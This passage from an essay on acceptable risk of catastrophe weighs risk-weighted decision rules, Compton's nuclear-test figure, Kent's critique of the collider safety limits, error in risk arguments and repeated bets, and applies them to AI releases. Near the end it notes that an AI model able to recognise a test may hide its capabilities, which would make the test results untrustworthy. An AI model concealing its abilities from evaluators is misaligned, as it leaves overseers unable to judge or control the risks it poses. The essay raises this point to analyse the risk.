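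Critics object that people who follow Buchak's formula can be inconsistent over time. Such a person may plan to take a gamble if she reaches a certain point, reach it without learning anything unexpected, and then refuse it. This is a drawback, though many people would accept it to keep a cautious attitude that seems reasonable to them.

Giving bad outcomes extra weight also doesn't always favour refusing. Suppose humanity faces a 4% risk over 40 years, and a launch would end that risk but carry a 1% risk of its own. With an r of q², the launch risk counts as about 2% and the risk of waiting as nearly 8%. The gap grows from 3 percentage points to about 6, so Buchak's formula strengthens the case for launching. A person who cares most about avoiding the worst outcome should choose the option that makes it least likely, and she has to estimate the probabilities to identify that option.

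### Three in a million

According to Häggström, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the largest risk of extinction from AI that a person would accept. Aaronson puts his own at 2%, because many other things threaten humanity and AI might save us from them. If those other threats carry a risk of 0.1% a year, as Binder assumed, they would take about 20 years to add up to 2%. Aaronson's figure is therefore reasonable only if those threats are worse than Binder assumed, or if AI will not get much safer in the next two decades. A 2% risk of extinction also means 160 million expected deaths.

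Häggström declines to give a figure of his own, saying only that it is far above 1 in 10^30 and far below the present risk, which he judges to be in double-digit percentages. He is wary of multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss, because decision theorists still disagree about whether this is a sound way to decide.

The best-known historical risk figure comes from the first nuclear test. In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the Manhattan Project, which the physicist Adrian Kent discusses in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). She reported him as saying that he would not have gone ahead if the chance of global catastrophe were greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

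Kent can't see how any meaningful calculation could have produced Compton's figure. In their report on igniting the atmosphere, the physicists argued from well-established principles that it was unreasonable to expect a runaway reaction. They gave no estimate of the risk and no results from which anyone could calculate one. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, a senior physicist on the project, about the figure. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

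But Compton never corrected the interview, as far as Kent knows, so Kent infers that Compton probably did say it and did think three in a million was about the highest risk he could accept. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk that high would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths. The war was killing more people than that on an average day. Someone who counted only expected deaths among the living could therefore have defended Compton's limit if the bomb would end the war even one day sooner.

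On Jonas's view, the wartime justification depends on the date. A German atomic bomb might have counted as a supreme evil in 1942, when the Allies feared that Germany would build one first. But Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the test. By then the project's leaders were accepting whatever risk they believed remained for the sake of the war against Japan, which had no prospect of building a bomb in time. The fifth step would have forbidden the test in either year if extinction was a well-grounded possibility, which it wasn't if Bethe was right about the physics.

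### Expected deaths from a collider

Kent wrote his paper because of a later dispute about a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. Some people feared that its collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself until it consumed the Earth. Most physicists found the theoretical arguments against this convincing, but two groups also looked for evidence that didn't depend on theory alone.

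One group pointed out that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years. If killer strangelets were easy to make, the Moon would have disappeared long ago. The other group made a similar argument about exploding stars. Its main result was that ten years of experiments had less than a 1 in 50 million chance of destroying the Earth. The most cautious version of the Moon argument gave a much weaker limit of about 1 in 100,000.

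Kent multiplied these limits by the world's population, then about 6 billion. The first allows up to 120 expected deaths and the second up to 60,000. He thinks it is clear that nobody would have authorised the collider if a radiation leak were certain to kill 120 members of the public. And if society is at all averse to large disasters, a gamble with 120 expected deaths is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths.

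When regulators judge a medicine that harms one patient in a million, they multiply the probability of harm by the number of people at risk. The leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to do the same for a disaster that would kill everyone. But if each of 6 billion people faced a separate 1 in 50 million risk of death, about 120 of them would die. It is hard to see why the risk should become negligible just because everyone would die together.

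Kent's criticism is narrower than it may sound, because 120 is an upper limit. The Moon's survival rules out a large risk but doesn't show how small the risk is, and if current theory is correct, the risk is exactly zero. Kent argues that a limit is reassuring by itself only if people would accept a risk that high. The group that studied exploding stars missed this when it claimed that its result made the collider safe to run for 500 million years, since its own limit allowed a high probability of destroying the Earth over that time. The group that relied on the Moon had described some of its results as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the claim after Kent objected.

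Kent looked for a better standard in British rules for storing nuclear waste, which aim to keep the yearly chance of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million. To keep expected deaths equally low, the yearly risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone must be below about 1 in 10^15, or one in a million billion. When he also counts future lives, the limit falls to 1 in 10^22.

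These standards suit an experiment whose main benefit is knowledge, but they would be far too strict for the shared-gain device, which could prevent most of the 62 million ordinary deaths a year. Refusing it at a risk of 1 in 10^14 would mean letting all those people die to avoid less than a ten-thousandth of an expected death. Kent accepts that benefits can justify a risk, but he objects to calling the risk negligible when the real argument is that it is worth taking.

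He also discusses the view that a new danger is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural ones. For example, the chance of an asteroid ten kilometres across hitting the Earth is about 1 in 100 million a year. The comparison would be useful if the new technology could stop asteroids. Otherwise the technology only adds to the danger, and the comparison doesn't excuse it, just as a poisoner can't excuse himself by pointing out that heart disease kills more people.

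### When the calculation itself is wrong

Very small risks raise another problem, which Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg analyse in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A calculated risk is correct only if the argument behind it is sound, so the true risk has two parts:

risk = P(sound) × risk if sound + P(flawed) × risk if flawed

Suppose the collider's 1 in 50 million limit were an actual estimate, but there was one chance in 1,000 that the argument contained a serious mistake, in which case the risk would be 1 in 10,000. These last two figures are invented, but neither seems extreme. The total risk is then about 1 in 8 million, six times the calculated figure, and the expected deaths rise from 120 to about 720. About five-sixths of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake, so making the original calculation more precise would do little to reduce it.

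Experts do make such mistakes. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had built the first atomic bomb, expected an explosion of about 6 megatons. The explosion was 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

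A single argument can therefore almost never establish a risk as low as 1 in 10^15. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, establishing that figure also requires separate evidence that the risk would be below 1 in 10^12 if the argument were wrong. Several independent arguments would help, but Kent notes that the physicists' arguments were not fully independent, because the evidence from the Moon also relied on theoretical assumptions about how strangelets behave.

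The possibility of error matters most when a technology could plausibly kill everyone and the only protection is an argument that it won't. It doesn't bring back the worry about crossing the street. The reasons for thinking that crossing is safe could also contain a mistake, but only a very strange mistake would make the end of the world likely.

AI developers don't have even a calculation like the physicists'. Häggström notes that OpenAI's 2023 technical report on its model GPT-4 concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and added that further research was needed. Developers rely mainly on tests, and he doubts that these can establish that the risk is small. Tests can't cover every situation a model will meet, and users may keep discovering new abilities for months after release. A model that can recognise a test may also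 hide what it can do, so the results are trustworthy only if the testers already have reason to trust the model. A claim that such a system had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would be little more than a guess.

When experts disagree about a risk, the higher estimates usually matter most. If two equally credible experts put the risk at 10% and at one in a million, the average is about 5%, and it would still be about 5% if the second expert had said one in a billion. Rendall describes a similar argument by the economist Martin Weitzman about two advisers, only one of whom thinks a house needs fire insurance. The owner shouldn't choose between them at random, because buying unnecessary insurance wastes only the premium, while wrongly going without it could mean losing the house. Wrongly refusing the shared-gain device also leads to deaths, so the reassuring expert deserves more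 consideration there than he would about insurance.

Kent recommends that society agree on a limit on acceptable risk before anyone proposes an experiment, and that experts with no stake in the experiment help judge whether it meets the limit. This would stop developers from calculating a risk first and then deciding that it is small enough, though mistakes would still be possible.

### Sixty-nine bets

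A risk limit set for one bet can also be far too high for a series of bets. If each bet has a 1% chance of killing everyone and the risks are independent, the chance of surviving n bets is 0.99^n, which falls just below 50% after 69 bets. With a risk of 0.1% per bet, it takes 693 bets to fall below 50%, and with a risk of 10% it takes only seven.

Even a person who thinks only of her own lifespan should worry about this. Suppose she takes the shared-gain device at a 50% risk, survives, and is offered another that would also multiply her remaining years by 35 at a 50% risk. She should accept by the same calculation that allowed her to take a risk of up to 97% the first time, and she should keep accepting for as long as the offers continue. After ten bets, the chance that she and everyone else are still alive is 1 in 1,024. Her expected lifespan increases with every bet, but only because of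 a tiny chance of an unimaginably long life. She would still accept every bet if she had moderate caution of Buchak's kind, with r(q) = q².

The risks are not always independent. If the only question in 1945 was whether an explosion of a certain size could ignite the air, one test that did not ignite it largely settled the matter, and 68 more tests of the same size would have added almost nothing to the danger. A new AI model differs from the last one, usually by being more capable, so having survived earlier releases is weaker evidence that the next will be safe. Sève reports that Jonas made a related objection to the belief that technology will always solve the problems it creates. It may solve them many times, but it is unlikely to do so every time.

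Humanity could allow repeated bets by limiting the total risk to, say, 1% and letting each bet use no more than half of what remained. The first could carry a risk of 0.5%, the second 0.25%, and the tenth about 1 in 100,000. The total would never exceed 1%, however many bets followed. But this requires measuring very small risks, which tests of AI models can't yet do. Rival companies would also have to share the same 1%. The first to launch could use up half of it, so they would need to agree on the shares beforehand.
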